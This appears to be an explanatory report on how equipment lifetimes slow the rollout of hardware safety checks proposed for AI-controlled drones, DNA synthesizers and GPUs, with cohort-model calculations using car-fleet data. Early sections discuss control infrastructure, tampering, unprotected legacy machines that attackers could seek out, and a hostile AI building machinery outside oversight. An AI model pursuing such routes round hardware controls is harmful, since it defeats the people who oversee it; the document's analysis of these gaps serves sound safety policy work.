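# How Equipment Lifetimes Limit the Rollout of Hardware Safety Mandates

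## Hardware safety checks and the equipment already in use

A hardware safety mandate requires manufacturers to build a safety feature into a machine before they sell it. Governments have long imposed such rules on cars and aircraft. Some AI safety researchers want similar rules for equipment that an AI system could use to act on the world, such as drones, factory controllers and DNA synthesizers (machines that build DNA strands from a typed sequence), and for GPUs, the chips that run most AI programs.

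A hardware-level safety check is a circuit or secured component that blocks a command unless set conditions hold, and that ordinary software cannot switch off. In most of the proposed uses, it would guard an actuator, which is a device that turns a command into a physical effect, such as a motor, valve, brake or synthesizer pump. "Actuator" here also refers to the machine that contains the device.

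A rule that applies only to new machines doesn't stop old ones from working. A drone sold the year before the rule takes effect can still fly, and its owner can keep it, store it or sell it. How much protection a mandate gives, and how soon, therefore depends partly on how long people keep their equipment.

### What the check does

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research set out the most sweeping version of the idea in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of mental work. They observe that an AGI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions. Even if nobody can see how an AI reaches its decisions, people can demand a mathematical proof that a proposed action obeys written rules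 and have a simple trusted device check that proof.

The device enforces a "provable contract". It receives a command together with evidence that the rules permit it. The evidence may be a cryptographic signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify; a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it; or proof-carrying code, a program that comes with a formal proof of how it will behave. The device tests the evidence against a formal specification, a requirement written precisely enough for a computer to test. It passes the command to the motor, pump or processor only if the evidence meets that specification.

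The scheme relies on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. Finding a proof may require searching exponentially many candidates, while a verifier for Metamath, an existing system for machine-checked mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python. A cheap component could therefore check a proof that only a very capable AI could have found, and the AI would not need to be trustworthy.

People disagree about what the proof would establish. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk criticising the approach, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that the synthesizer proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answered that he and Tegmark meant for a biosafety board to draw up a list of permitted sequences and for a gatekeeper between the AI and the synthesizer to block everything else. He said they had never meant a machine to work out which sequences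 are harmless. The paper's wording ("a proof of safety") suggests the stronger reading, in which a machine does work that out, but the list would be much easier to build. Equipment lifetimes affect both versions equally, because both need a component installed in the synthesizer.

The component also has to resist tampering by the machine's owner. *Provably safe systems* calls for sensors that detect tampering and for the deletion of cryptographic keys when it occurs (zeroisation). Omohundro later added that this protection must be part of the device's core operation, which suggests that a separate box attached to an old synthesizer would be a poor substitute. *Provably safe systems* also provides for "meta-contracts" that govern how people amend the rules, so the rules can become stricter after a machine is sold, but only machines that already have the component can receive the update.

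### The pandemic example

Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate the proposal with a bioterrorism scenario from a 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks by the Center for AI Safety. A terrorist group uses an AGI to design the DNA and protein shell of a lethal virus, along with the steps for making it. The group hires a chemistry laboratory to synthesize the DNA and put it into the shell. AGI-controlled drones then spread the virus over a crowded area, and AI-run social media accounts spread the group's message afterwards.

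Tegmark and Omohundro argue that provably safe infrastructure could stop this attack at every stage. They describe a world in which every machine already has its check. A mandate date is the day from which every new unit sold must have the check. The table compares their checks with the situation shortly after that date, when most machines in use are older than the rule.

| Stage | Check in the finished system | What happens with older equipment |
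|---|---|---|
| Designing the virus | The design AI produces only designs that are provably safe for humans | An unrestricted design program still works on an older computer |
| Running the AI | Data-centre GPUs run only certified programs | An older GPU runs whatever its operator loads |
| Supplying the chips | Chip plants sell no GPUs without the check | GPUs already sold stay in use and can change hands |
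| Making the DNA | The synthesizer does not operate without a proof of safety | An older synthesizer builds the sequence |
| Releasing the virus | The drone's control system does not permit flight without a proof of safety | An older drone takes off |
| Spreading the message | Accounts need proof that a human runs them | Depends on the online service more than on the age of any machine |

Old hardware thus carries out the command at three physical points: the GPU, the synthesizer and the drone. Safety at the design stage depends on the GPU, because a rule about what design software may produce has little effect if people can run other software. The check at the chip plant, by contrast, restricts sales. It is the only part of the example that describes how protected machines would come into use, and it takes effect only as fast as buyers replace or add chips.

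In this scenario the terrorists hire a laboratory instead of buying a synthesizer, so the age of the laboratory's machine is what matters. A group that can shop around may find a laboratory that still uses an old model. Because the attack needs all of its physical stages to succeed, complete protection at one unavoidable stage would be enough to stop it. But complete protection is hard to achieve when attackers can look for unprotected machines, a problem covered in a later section.

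### The dispute over replacing hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro's mandate would require all providers of sufficiently powerful hardware to ensure that it does not run code lacking a proof of compliance. They compare this with the US Food and Drug Administration, which requires companies to show that a drug is safe before they market it. If the mandate worked the same way, it would apply when hardware is sold and would not cover equipment that customers already own. But a company that rents out computing power is also a provider of hardware, and a regulator could hold it responsible for the chips already in its racks. Tegmark and Omohundro do not choose between these readings. They insist that every sensitive device, including DNA synthesizers and military drones, must come under provable contracts, but they do not explain how this would be done for existing devices.

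*Provably safe systems* gives an order of priority that starts with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, followed by the GPUs that run AGIs, the factories that make those GPUs and the supply chains behind them. It gives no dates and does not discuss retrofitting or scrapping machines already in use. The only question about duration it addresses is whether automating the writing and verification of programs would take decades. It replies that researchers had also expected the abilities of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, to take decades. That may be a fair answer about software. Faster theorem-proving could bring safe synthesizers to market sooner, but it would not by itself remove old ones from laboratories.

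They are more specific about the danger, citing median forecasts from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, which at the time put the arrival of AGI at 2027 or 2032 depending on the definition. Those dates were roughly four to nine years after the paper's publication. The paper does not discuss whether synthesizers, drones or chips would be replaced in that time.

The paper does not say that its proposal should cover only new machines while old ones wear out. A rule for new machines only is the most familiar way to regulate equipment, but it is just one way to carry out the proposal. Buying up old equipment is another. The paper asks whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion, against a world economy it puts at $105 trillion a year, and people willing to consider such sums could also consider paying to replace old machines.

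The fullest published criticism comes from Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. He mostly questions whether anyone can prove things about the physical world at all and does not discuss replacement times, but two of his points are relevant to them. He notes that the synthesizers and drones now in use have no such guarantees, so a rollout would start from nothing. He also asks how an owner could know that the proof supplied with a machine describes that particular machine. It would not if the machine had a hidden backdoor or a manufacturing defect, and an inspector might have to take the machine apart down to its smallest components to rule these out. Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical systems would need intensive and continuous physical inspection. If he is right, a count of machines sold with the check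 would overstate the number actually protected.

Replying in the comments, Omohundro was franker about the transition than the paper had been. He wrote that he and Tegmark were advocating an upgrade of humanity's entire infrastructure. He agreed that moving from current technology to provably safe replacements would be very challenging and might involve great hardship and loss of life. He expected a period in which older systems, never designed for verification, would be open to attack. He also doubted that society would replace its power grid controllers, train network controllers, satellite networks or voting machines until some big event forced it to, and he advised having detailed plans ready for that moment.

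That last expectation matters for any calculation based on equipment lifetimes, because replacement forced by a catastrophe could happen much faster than replacement through ordinary wear and retirement, though it would come after the harm had occurred.

In the same discussion he gave an example of protecting machines without replacing them. Rowhammer is an attack on computer memory in which repeated access to some cells flips bits in neighbouring ones. He wrote that better chips would be the ideal remedy, but a great many vulnerable chips are already in use, so he proposed using AI to rewrite programs to avoid the dangerous access patterns. This could help an owner who wants protection, but it does much less against one who means harm, because that owner can run the original program.

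Another commenter objected that a hostile AI might build its own machinery in hiding, outside any protected infrastructure. Omohundro agreed that this was potentially a huge problem. His end state requires all AIs to operate under a single proven infrastructure, and he thought the risk would be highest before it exists. He did not estimate how long that period would last. In a separate exchange in September 2024, the month OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, Omohundro suggested that infrastructure might need hardening sooner than many had expected and that coarse protective measures might have to come first, but he set no schedule for them.

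### Service life as a lower limit

The installed base is all the units of a kind in use at a given time. Coverage is the share of the installed base that has the required safety check. A forward-fit rule applies only to newly built or newly sold units, while a retrofit adds the check to units already in use. A unit's service life runs from its first use to its final retirement, even if it is resold in between.

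The claim to be tested is that under a forward-fit rule, service life limits how soon a given share of machines can carry the check. If 1,000 synthesizers each last exactly 20 years and their ages are spread evenly, laboratories retire and replace 50 a year. Half of the machines then carry the check 10 years after the mandate date, and 90 percent do after 18 years. Real service lives vary, and the next section gives the general calculation.

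The claim holds only under three conditions:

- Nobody retrofits the old units. A cheap and reliable retrofit would break the link between coverage and retirement altogether.
- Nobody retires old units early. A ban on their use, a buy-back scheme or a scare that sends owners shopping would each shorten the wait.
- No units carry the check before the mandate date. If makers had fitted it voluntarily for some years, or had sold machines with a dormant secured component that an update could activate, coverage would start above zero.

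The third condition is more plausible than it may seem, because Tegmark and Omohundro note that Apple already builds secure components into all its products. However, those components store keys and encrypt data, and do not decide whether a drone may fly. The paper also describes chips that stop working unless they keep receiving digital tokens that expire, which would let a regulator shut them down remotely. Regulators could not use this method to retire older equipment early, because chips built without the mechanism need no tokens.

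The example also keeps the number of machines constant. If the installed base is growing, coverage rises faster because the added machines have the check too, but growth does not remove any old machines. Late compliance, exemptions and a rush to buy unprotected models before the mandate date all make the wait longer than the minimum.

As of October 2026, no country appears to require new GPUs, synthesizers or drones to block any action that lacks a machine-checked proof of safety. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro listed a working framework for such hardware among the problems they hoped other researchers would solve. Nobody has observed such a rollout, so the evidence has to come from rules for other equipment where a regulator set a date, manufacturers complied and there are counts of the machines.

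## Calculating coverage from service lifetimes

Machines of the same kind retire at different ages, so a coverage date can't be read directly from a service life. People who study vehicle fleets account for this with a cohort model, which follows each year's new vehicles until the last one is retired. Held, Rosat and colleagues (2021), in *Lifespans of passenger cars in Europe*, call cohort models "the instrument of choice" for working out how fast new cars replace old ones. The same arithmetic works for any equipment that people buy new and eventually retire.

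### The cohort model

A cohort is all the units that entered use in the same year. The survival function, written S(a), is the share of a cohort still in use at age a. If 100 pumps entered use in 2010 and 80 of them were still in use in 2025, then S(15) is 0.8. The function starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the cohort ages.

Suppose manufacturers sell B units every year, the survival function never changes, and every unit sold from the mandate date on carries the check. Coverage then follows in four steps.

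1. The number of units in use at age a is B × S(a).
2. Adding up all ages gives the installed base, B × ∫₀^∞ S(a) da. The integral equals the mean service life, m, so the installed base is B × m.
3. After t years, the units with the check are those younger than t. There are B × ∫₀ᵗ S(a) da of them.
4. Dividing the third step by the second gives coverage, and B cancels:

C(t) = (1/m) ∫₀ᵗ S(a) da

Market size therefore doesn't affect how long it takes to reach a given level of coverage. A country with a thousand synthesizers and a country with a million reach 50 percent coverage at the same time if their machines last equally long.

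Under the formula, coverage t years after the mandate date is the share of the installed base younger than t years, so anyone with a breakdown of machines by age can read coverage from it without fitting a curve. For example, IDF's *Mexico's Vehicles in Operation Reach Record 36.1 Million at Year-End 2025* (2026) puts model years 2016 to 2025 at 37.9 percent of all vehicles in use in Mexico. If every vehicle from model year 2016 onwards had carried some new device, about 38 percent of the fleet would have had it after ten years. Using today's age breakdown to predict the next ten years assumes that sales and lifetimes stay as they are.

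### Why the last machines take so long

In the earlier example, each of the 1,000 synthesizers lasted exactly 20 years, and laboratories replaced 50 a year. If half of the synthesizers sold instead last 10 years and the other half last 30, the mean is still 20 years, and laboratories still buy 50 a year.

For the first ten years, coverage grows as fast as it did when all the machines had the same lifetime, because every new machine replaces an unprotected one. It reaches 50 percent. Then the short-lived machines bought just after the mandate date start to wear out. Of the 50 machines that laboratories buy each year, 25 now replace machines that already had the check and only 25 replace unprotected ones, so coverage grows half as fast. It reaches 95 percent after 28 years instead of 19.

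Long-lived machines also make up a larger share of the installed base than of sales. Half of the synthesizers sold are long-lived, but these stay in use three times as long as the others, so they make up 750 of the 1,000 in use on the mandate date.

Real lifetimes vary more smoothly than this. The usual curve for them is the Weibull function, which engineers use for failures that become more likely with age. Written in terms of the mean service life, as Held and colleagues write it, it is

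S(a) = exp[−(Γ(1 + 1/k) × a/m)^k]

The shape k sets how tightly retirements cluster around the mean. Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-whole numbers, and it supplies a constant that keeps the mean equal to m. With k = 1, a unit's yearly risk of retirement is the same at every age. With k = 2, the risk rises in proportion to age, and with k = 3, it rises with the square of age. At very high values of k, all units retire at almost the same age.

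Shape 2 is convenient because its integral has a standard name. The constant is √π/2, or about 0.886, and coverage becomes

C(t) = erf(0.886 t/m)

where erf is the error function, which most spreadsheet programs include. The table gives the waiting time for several levels of coverage as multiples of the mean service life. Its last column gives the mean age of the units in use, which is needed below.

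| Pattern of lifetimes | 50% coverage | 90% | 95% | 99% | Mean age of units in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical lifetimes | 0.50 m | 0.90 m | 0.95 m | 0.99 m | 0.50 m |
| Weibull, shape 3 | 0.51 m | 1.11 m | 1.27 m | 1.57 m | 0.57 m |
| Weibull, shape 2 | 0.54 m | 1.31 m | 1.56 m | 2.06 m | 0.64 m |
| Constant yearly risk (shape 1) | 0.69 m | 2.30 m | 3.00 m | 4.61 m | 1.00 m |

The first column of waiting times hardly varies among the first three rows, while the 99 percent column doubles. This is because coverage grows at S(t)/m a year, and S is 1 for every pattern on the mandate date. Coverage therefore always starts rising at 1/m a year, or 5 percentage points a year with a mean life of 20 years. It differs noticeably between patterns only once many of the compliant units have themselves retired. Under shape 2 with the same mean, 82 percent of the first compliant cohort is still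 in use after ten years.

Late in the rollout, the only units still not covered are those that have lasted far longer than average, and the patterns differ most in how many of these units there are. Under shape 2, coverage is 79 percent after 20 years and is growing by 2.3 points a year. After 40 years, it is almost 99 percent and is growing by only 0.2 points a year.

A mean service life is therefore enough to estimate fairly well when half the machines will have a check. A reliable estimate of when nearly all of them will have one also requires measurements of how long the oldest machines last.

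The model treats every machine the same, regardless of how much its owner uses it. It also ignores any effect the rule may have on how long people keep their old machines. Later sections cover both issues.

### Growing sales and early fitting

If sales grow by a steady rate g each year, older cohorts started out smaller than recent ones. To allow for this, each age gets a weight of exp(−ga):

C(t) = ∫₀ᵗ exp(−ga) S(a) da ÷ ∫₀^∞ exp(−ga) S(a) da

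With a mean life of 20 years, a Weibull shape parameter of 2 and sales growing by 5 percent a year, coverage reaches 50 percent after 7.2 years and 95 percent after 24 years. With constant sales, it takes 10.8 and 31 years.

That improvement overstates the progress in retiring old machines. After 24 years the installed base has grown to 3.3 times its size on the mandate date, so the 5 percent without the check amounts to about 17 machines for every 100 in use when the rule began. With constant sales, only 13 of those 100 would still be running. More survive under growth because a fast-growing stock is younger on the mandate date, so its machines have more years left.

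If manufacturers had put the check in a constant share v of their sales before the mandate date, the uncovered share at any time would be (1 − v) times what it would otherwise have been. With v at 30 percent and the same 20-year life, shape 2 and constant sales, coverage reaches 50 percent five years sooner. It reaches 95 percent only two and a half years sooner, because most of the very old machines still lack the check.

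If every unit sold in the five years before the mandate date had the check, coverage reaches each level five years sooner than if fitting had begun on that date. In practice, voluntary fitting tends to spread gradually, so the calculation must use the share of units sold each year that had the check.

### Three estimates of how long American cars last

*U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (S&P Global Mobility, 2025) contains enough figures for a worked example. The United States had 289 million cars and light trucks in use, with a mean age of 12.8 years. Owners registered a little over 16 million new ones in 2024, and about 4.5 percent of the fleet went out of use each year.

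These figures give three estimates of mean service life:

- Dividing the fleet by yearly sales gives 289/16, or 18 years.
- Inverting the scrappage rate gives 1/0.045, or 22 years.
- Dividing the mean age by 0.64, the ratio for shape 2, gives 20 years.

All three would agree if the fleet stayed the same size and vehicle lifetimes had a shape parameter of 2, but the American fleet is growing. Scrapping removes 4.5 percent of its 289 million vehicles each year, or 13 million, while 16 million enter. The difference of 3 million matches the growth that S&P Global Mobility reports.

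Sales growth makes the first estimate too short and the second too long. When older cohorts started out smaller than recent ones, the fleet is small compared with current sales, so dividing the fleet by sales underestimates the mean life. Retirements are also low, because they come mostly from those smaller cohorts, so inverting the scrappage rate overestimates it. With 1 percent yearly growth and a shape parameter of 2, a true mean of about 20.5 years would produce estimates of 18.1 and 22.1 years, very close to the observed pair.

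The sales estimate also depends on the year. Fortune (2024) put American sales at 13.9 million in 2022, when supply problems held back production, and 15.6 million in 2023. With 2022 sales, the first method gives a lifetime of more than 20 years. The supply problems did not make cars last longer, so an average over several years of sales is safer.

The third estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the lifetime distribution. A mean age of 12.8 years implies a mean life of about 22.6 years with a shape parameter of 3, and 25.6 years if all vehicles lasted equally long. If vehicles had the same risk of being retired every year, mean life would be 12.8 years. Weak sales also raise the mean age by leaving fewer young vehicles in the fleet. According to S&P Global Mobility's *Average Age of Vehicles in the US Continues to Rise* (2024), Americans had 98 million vehicles under six years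 old in 2019 and fewer than 90 million at the start of 2024.

Dividing a fleet by its annual sales, or inverting its scrappage rate, can give a badly wrong lifetime when the fleet is split by vehicle type. In the roughly four years to January 2024, S&P Global Mobility counted just over 13 million new passenger cars and 27 million that left use. For light trucks, which include sport utility vehicles, it counted nearly 45 million new ones and 26 million that left use. With roughly 100 million cars and 186 million light trucks in use, dividing by annual sales gives lifetimes of about 30 years for cars and 17 for trucks, while inverting the scrappage rate gives about 15 years for cars and 29 for trucks. Neither type lasts twice as long as the other. The estimates are distorted because American buyers have been switching from cars to trucks, so the car fleet is shrinking while the truck fleet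 grows. A regulator predicting coverage should therefore group together all the machines that buyers treat as substitutes.

More recent figures barely change the result. The Auto Care Association's *New Report* (2026) puts the mean age at 12.9 years. *새차 너무 비싸”…차 한번 사면 13년씩 타는 미국인들* (2026), from 헤럴드경제 미주판, the US edition of a Korean business daily, cites the Japanese newspaper Nikkei for a mean of 13 years at the start of 2026. Under shape 2, these ages imply mean lives of 20.3 and 20.4 years.

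### Coverage dates for American cars

Twenty years is a reasonable central figure, and we can test it against S&P Global Mobility's breakdowns by age. With a mean life of 20 years and shape 2, the formula gives a 29 percent share for vehicles under six years old. The 2024 count was a little under 90 million out of 286 million, or about 31 percent. For vehicles aged 6 to 14, the formula gives 33 to 36 percent, depending on whether the group includes vehicles in their fifteenth year, and the observed share was nearly 38 percent. S&P Global Mobility (2023) counted almost 122 million vehicles over 12 years old, about 43 percent of the fleet, and the formula gives 42 to 45 percent.

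The formula can also be tested on Mexico, where IDF reports a mean age of 16.2 years. With a shape parameter of 2, that implies a mean life of about 25 years and 38 percent coverage after ten years, which is the share IDF observed. The agreement is partly luck, because the formula assumes constant sales and the Mexican fleet grew by 2.8 percent in 2025.

None of these counts provides much data on vehicles over 25 or 30 years old, so they support the early part of the curve better than the tail. The next table therefore varies both the mean life and the shape, and shows the years from the mandate date to each level of coverage.

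| Assumptions for US cars and light trucks | 50% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean life 18 years, shape 2 | 9.7 | 28.1 | 37.0 |
| Mean life 20 years, shape 2 | 10.8 | 31.3 | 41.1 |
| Mean life 22 years, shape 2 | 11.8 | 34.4 | 45.2 |
| Mean life 20.5 years, shape 2, 1% yearly growth | 10.1 | 30.3 | 40.2 |
| Mean life 20 years, shape 3 | 10.2 | 25.5 | 31.4 |

If a rule took effect in January 2027, half the fleet would be covered in 2037, 95 percent in 2058 and 99 percent in 2068, based on the second row. In a fleet of 289 million vehicles, the last 5 percent is more than 14 million, and the last 1 percent is nearly 3 million.

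Across the table, the date when half the fleet is covered varies by about two years, while the date for 99 percent coverage varies by 14. The choice between shape 2 and shape 3 alone moves the 99 percent date by almost ten years. Shape 2 may overstate how long the last units take to be replaced. Held and colleagues allowed shapes from 2 to 6 when they fitted Weibull curves to European car fleets, so shape 2 was the slowest pattern they considered.

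Coverage takes longer when vehicles last longer. The mean age of American vehicles was 10.4 years in 2008, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판, and has risen by more than two and a half years since. Aftermarket Matters' *Low vehicle scrappage rates to fuel aftermarket growth* (2026) reports an estimate by Lang Marketing, a research firm, that scrappage rates between 2015 and 2025 averaged about a fifth below those of the previous 15 years. As a result, about 22 million fewer vehicles were scrapped. In a steady fleet, a lasting fall of one fifth in the scrappage rate would lengthen the mean life by a quarter. If the mean life now rose from 20 years to 25 in this way, 95 percent coverage would take 39 years instead of 31.

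Mobility Global's *U.S. Vehicle Sales Unlikely to Regain Pre-Pandemic Levels This Decade* (2026) forecasts sales of 16.1 million vehicles in 2026, about the same as in 2024, so sales seem unlikely to speed up the rollout. At that rate and with a 20-year mean life, the fleet would eventually settle at around 322 million vehicles. The Auto Care Association expects the fleet to pass 301 million by 2029, which is still some way from the constant size that the simplest formula assumes. Sales have not been rising, so the gap seems to come from owners keeping their vehicles longer.

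### Figures that people mistake for service life

Published "lifetimes" often measure something other than service life, and most of the alternatives are shorter. Suppose a laboratory buys a DNA synthesizer, spreads its cost over five years in its accounts, and sells it to another laboratory after seven. The manufacturer stops supplying parts and software after ten years, and the second laboratory scraps the machine when it is 18 years old. Someone could truthfully report any of these numbers as the synthesizer's life.

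The machine's accounting life is five years. Accountants choose this period to spread its cost or follow a tax rule, and the machine can still run well after its book value reaches zero. The first owner keeps it for seven years, which matters to a manufacturer that wants to know when customers will return, but the machine stays in service after it is resold. The manufacturer supports it for ten years. When support ends, some owners may buy a replacement, but others use spare parts from other sources or accept the risk of a breakdown.

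The coverage formula uses the 18-year service life, not the accounting life. If all synthesizers had that mean service life and a shape parameter of 2, coverage would reach 95 percent after 28 years. A planner who used the accounting life would expect 95 percent coverage after eight years.

Mean fleet age causes the most confusion with cars. Despite its title, SlashGear's *The Average Lifespan Of Automobiles On The Road Is Increasing* (2026) reports the mean age of American passenger cars, which was 8.9 years in 2000 and 14.5 in 2025. The headline in 헤럴드경제 미주판 presents the same kind of statistic as a holding time, stating that Americans drive a car for 13 years once they buy it. But the mean is taken over vehicles that are partway through their lives, and many of them have already changed hands.

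Salkunrakentaja's *Suomalaiset ajavat yhä vanhoilla autoilla* (2026) gives a mean age of 13.9 years for Finnish passenger cars in use in 2025 and 23 years for scrapped cars. Their ratio is 0.60, between the values for shape 2 and shape 3.

Growth can widen the gap between mean age and service life much further. Carscoops' *The Average Chinese Car Is Under 7 Years Old* (2026) compares that figure with nearly 13 years in the United States. A fleet with a 20-year mean life would also have a mean age of 7 years if sales had been growing by about 9 percent a year, so the comparison doesn't show that Chinese cars last half as long. Mean age is also a poor guide to the service life of any new product. Battery-electric cars in the United States had a mean age of 3.7 years in S&P Global Mobility's 2025 figures, mainly because people bought most of them recently.

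### Ages at retirement and other measurement problems

Averaging the ages of machines scrapped this year underestimates service life when the number of machines in use is growing.

In the earlier example, half of the synthesizers last 10 years and half last 30. If sales double every 20 years, the short-lived machines retiring this year were sold 10 years ago, and the long-lived ones were sold 30 years ago, when sales were half as large. Two machines therefore retire at age 10 for every one that retires at age 30, and their mean age is 16.7 years, although the true mean life is 20. With a smooth curve of shape 2, the same true mean and 5 percent yearly growth, the mean age at retirement is 15.4 years. An analyst who uses this mean retirement age in the growth-weighted formula counts the growth twice and predicts full coverage too early.

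The distortion is greatest for recently introduced products. If a company first sold a drone six years ago, no scrapped one can be older than six, so the average scrapping age reflects only the drones that failed early. Falling sales raise the average instead, because there are fewer young machines to scrap. Finnish buyers registered 71,888 new cars in 2025, the fewest since 1994, so the Finnish scrapping age of 23 years may be somewhat above the mean life of a car there.

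Held and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing the number of cars of a given age still in the fleet by the number of new cars registered that many years earlier. This compares each cohort only with its own starting size, so growth in sales cancels out. Repeating the division for every age gives the survival function, including whatever part of the tail the records cover.

The method requires a count of machines by age and sales records that go back at least as far as the oldest machines. Even where governments register every vehicle, the count can be wrong. Poland's register lists more than 24.2 million passenger cars, but Interia's *Auta w Polsce są coraz starsze. Padł kolejny rekord* reports an estimate by the research firm Samar that only about 21.1 million are in use. By that estimate, the full register overstates the fleet by about 15 percent. Most of the error would fall on the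 oldest cars, so it would most distort estimates of how many machines stay in use long after most have been scrapped.

Finland's transport agency, Traficom, dealt with a similar problem in 2025 by taking about 105,000 cars and vans off the list of vehicles in use, because nobody had inspected them or paid tax on them for years. Their mean age was 35 years. Removing them lowered the official mean age of the passenger car fleet to 13.2 years. Counted as before, it would have risen by 0.3 years to 13.9.

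Cross-border trade in used cars creates a further difficulty. Held and colleagues measure how long a car stays in a national fleet before its owner scraps it or sells it abroad. That is the right measure for a government that wants to know coverage on its own roads. But when many cars leave as used exports, this time is shorter than service life, and the exported cars keep running in another country without the check. In countries that import many used cars, the survival figure can even exceed 100 percent, because the count of survivors includes cars first registered abroad and the record of new sales does not.

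## Cars and trucks

Held and colleagues collected sales records and age counts for cars from 71 national sources, covering 31 countries: every EU member except Bulgaria, plus the United Kingdom, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. They had to include cross-border trade in their survival curves because Europeans buy and sell so many used cars abroad. Their results are the broadest set of measured car lifetimes for Europe. The best test of the coverage formula comes from the United States, where an insurance research body has tracked the spread of safety features through the national fleet for decades.

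### Survival curves for 31 countries

Held and colleagues compared the number of cars of each age still in use in 2016 with the number originally registered, then fitted a Weibull curve for each country. The curve fits the German data almost perfectly but does not fit the Lithuanian data at all, because dealers import so many used cars into Lithuania. The Lithuanian fleet had about seven 14-year-old cars for every new car registered there 14 years earlier.

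A survival curve cannot rise above 100 percent, so the researchers added a bell-shaped bump to it, centred on a typical age for imported cars. They needed the bump for 14 of the 31 countries, and it raised the average goodness of fit from 0.73 to 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. The Netherlands had records of imports and exports by age, and when the researchers corrected for both, the Dutch data followed a plain Weibull curve again.

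Mean car lifespans range from 8.0 years in Luxembourg to 35.1 in Poland, and the average over the 31 countries is 21.8. Cars stay in eastern European fleets about ten years longer than in western ones.

The table applies the coverage formula to five countries where the plain Weibull curve was enough. It assumes that sales are constant and that no cars had the check before the mandate date.

| Country | Mean time in the national fleet (years) | Shape | Years to 50% coverage | Years to 95% |
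|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | 8.0 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 12.5 |
| United Kingdom | 14.2 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 16.4 |
| Germany | 14.8 | 2.4 | 7.7 | 20.9 |
| Italy | 19.6 | 2.7 | 10.1 | 26.1 |
| Finland | 24.9 | 3.2 | 12.7 | 31.0 |

British and German cars stay in the fleet for nearly the same time on average, and the two countries reach 50 percent within half a year of each other. But Germany takes more than four years longer to reach 95 percent, because its cars leave the fleet at more varied ages.

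The figures for the importing countries are less reliable. The researchers fitted the Weibull curve first, then held it fixed while they added the bump. A Weibull curve cannot exceed 100 percent, but the data did, so the closest fit was a curve that stayed near 100 percent for as long as possible and then dropped steeply. That probably explains why all 14 importing countries ended up with a shape of exactly 6, the highest value the researchers allowed, and it may have lengthened the mean lifespans too. Poland's 35.1 years would be further inflated if the Polish count included cars that exist only on the register, which Samar puts at about 3 million. Poland clearly keeps its cars for a long time, but 35 years is not a reliable measurement of how long.

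### What exports do to the tail

Most cars leave Luxembourg in working order, so its 8 years falls far short of their service life.

Suppose every car lasts 20 years. Its first owner lives in a rich country and sells it after 10 years to a buyer in a poorer one, where it runs for another 10. Both countries start requiring a new safety feature on the same day. The rich country reaches full coverage after 10 years. At that point the poorer country has no coverage, because every car it has imported was built before the rule. Its coverage then climbs to 100 percent over the next decade. Its own mandate made no difference, because hardly anyone there buys new cars.

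The 10-year figure is enough to forecast the rollout in the rich country, but a forecast for both countries needs the full 20 years. After 10 years, the rich country, which wrote the rule first, has completed its rollout, but half of all the cars in the two countries still lack the feature.

Governments setting road safety rules mostly care about their own roads. A rule meant to keep unprotected machines from people who would misuse them also has to account for old machines sent abroad, because an attacker can work in whichever country has them. Such a rule depends on the machines' full service life, which national fleet records rarely contain. Held and colleagues found age-by-age import records for only nine countries and export records for two.

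### Stability control, the main test

Electronic stability control (ESC) brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid. Manufacturers build it into the brakes and steering sensors, so owners do not normally add it to an old car. The first cars with ESC reached American buyers in model year 1995, and the US government has required it on all new light vehicles since September 1, 2011.

The rollout figures come from *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024), by the Highway Loss Data Institute, an American nonprofit that collects insurance data. The institute records whether a feature was standard, optional or not offered for every combination of model year, make and model line, then matches these records to counts of registered vehicles. A feature is "available" on a vehicle if it was standard or optional, and a vehicle is "equipped" only if it has the feature.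 The institute estimates how many vehicles are equipped from identification numbers that 13 manufacturers supplied. It had no data on how many buyers chose optional ESC, so all its ESC figures are for availability and somewhat overstate the share of vehicles with the system.

Electronic stability control (ESC) was available on 7 percent of registered vehicles in 2004, 47 percent in 2014 and 80 percent in 2023. With a mean life of 20 years and a shape parameter of 2, the formula gives 15 percent for 2014, three years after the rule took effect, and 55 percent for 2023. These estimates are much too low because the formula assumes that no vehicles had ESC before the rule, when manufacturers had already been selling cars with it for 16 years. In 2014, about two thirds of the vehicles with ESC available were older than the rule.

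A fairer test starts the formula from the 2014 count. Starting from zero, the formula reaches 47 percent coverage after 10 years, so the 2014 fleet was roughly where it would have been if every new vehicle had offered ESC since 2004. Nine years after 2014, the formula gives 77 percent under shape 2 and 82 percent under shape 3, compared with the institute's count of 80 percent.

Using one lifetime and one starting count is a simplification, because some vehicles without ESC in 2014 were only four or five years old and had many years left, while some older luxury cars already had ESC. The formula still came within three percentage points over nine years. This also supports the 20-year estimate for American vehicles, which was based on fleet sizes, sales and ages, without any data on safety features.

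The date for reaching 95 percent is still a forecast. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2015) put it at 2032, and the 2024 bulletin moved it to 2034. The formula, applied to the 2014 count, gives 2030 with a shape of 3 and 2035 with a shape of 2.

Part of the two-year slip comes from a change in the sales assumption. In 2015 the institute assumed that sales would grow by 2.0 percent a year, the average of the previous 30 years. By 2024 the 30-year average had fallen to 0.7 percent, and the institute used that instead. Under the formula, this change alone would delay the date by somewhat less than a year. Actual sales were also weak. New registrations fell by 22 percent in 2020, recovered in 2021 and fell by another 11 percent in 2022.

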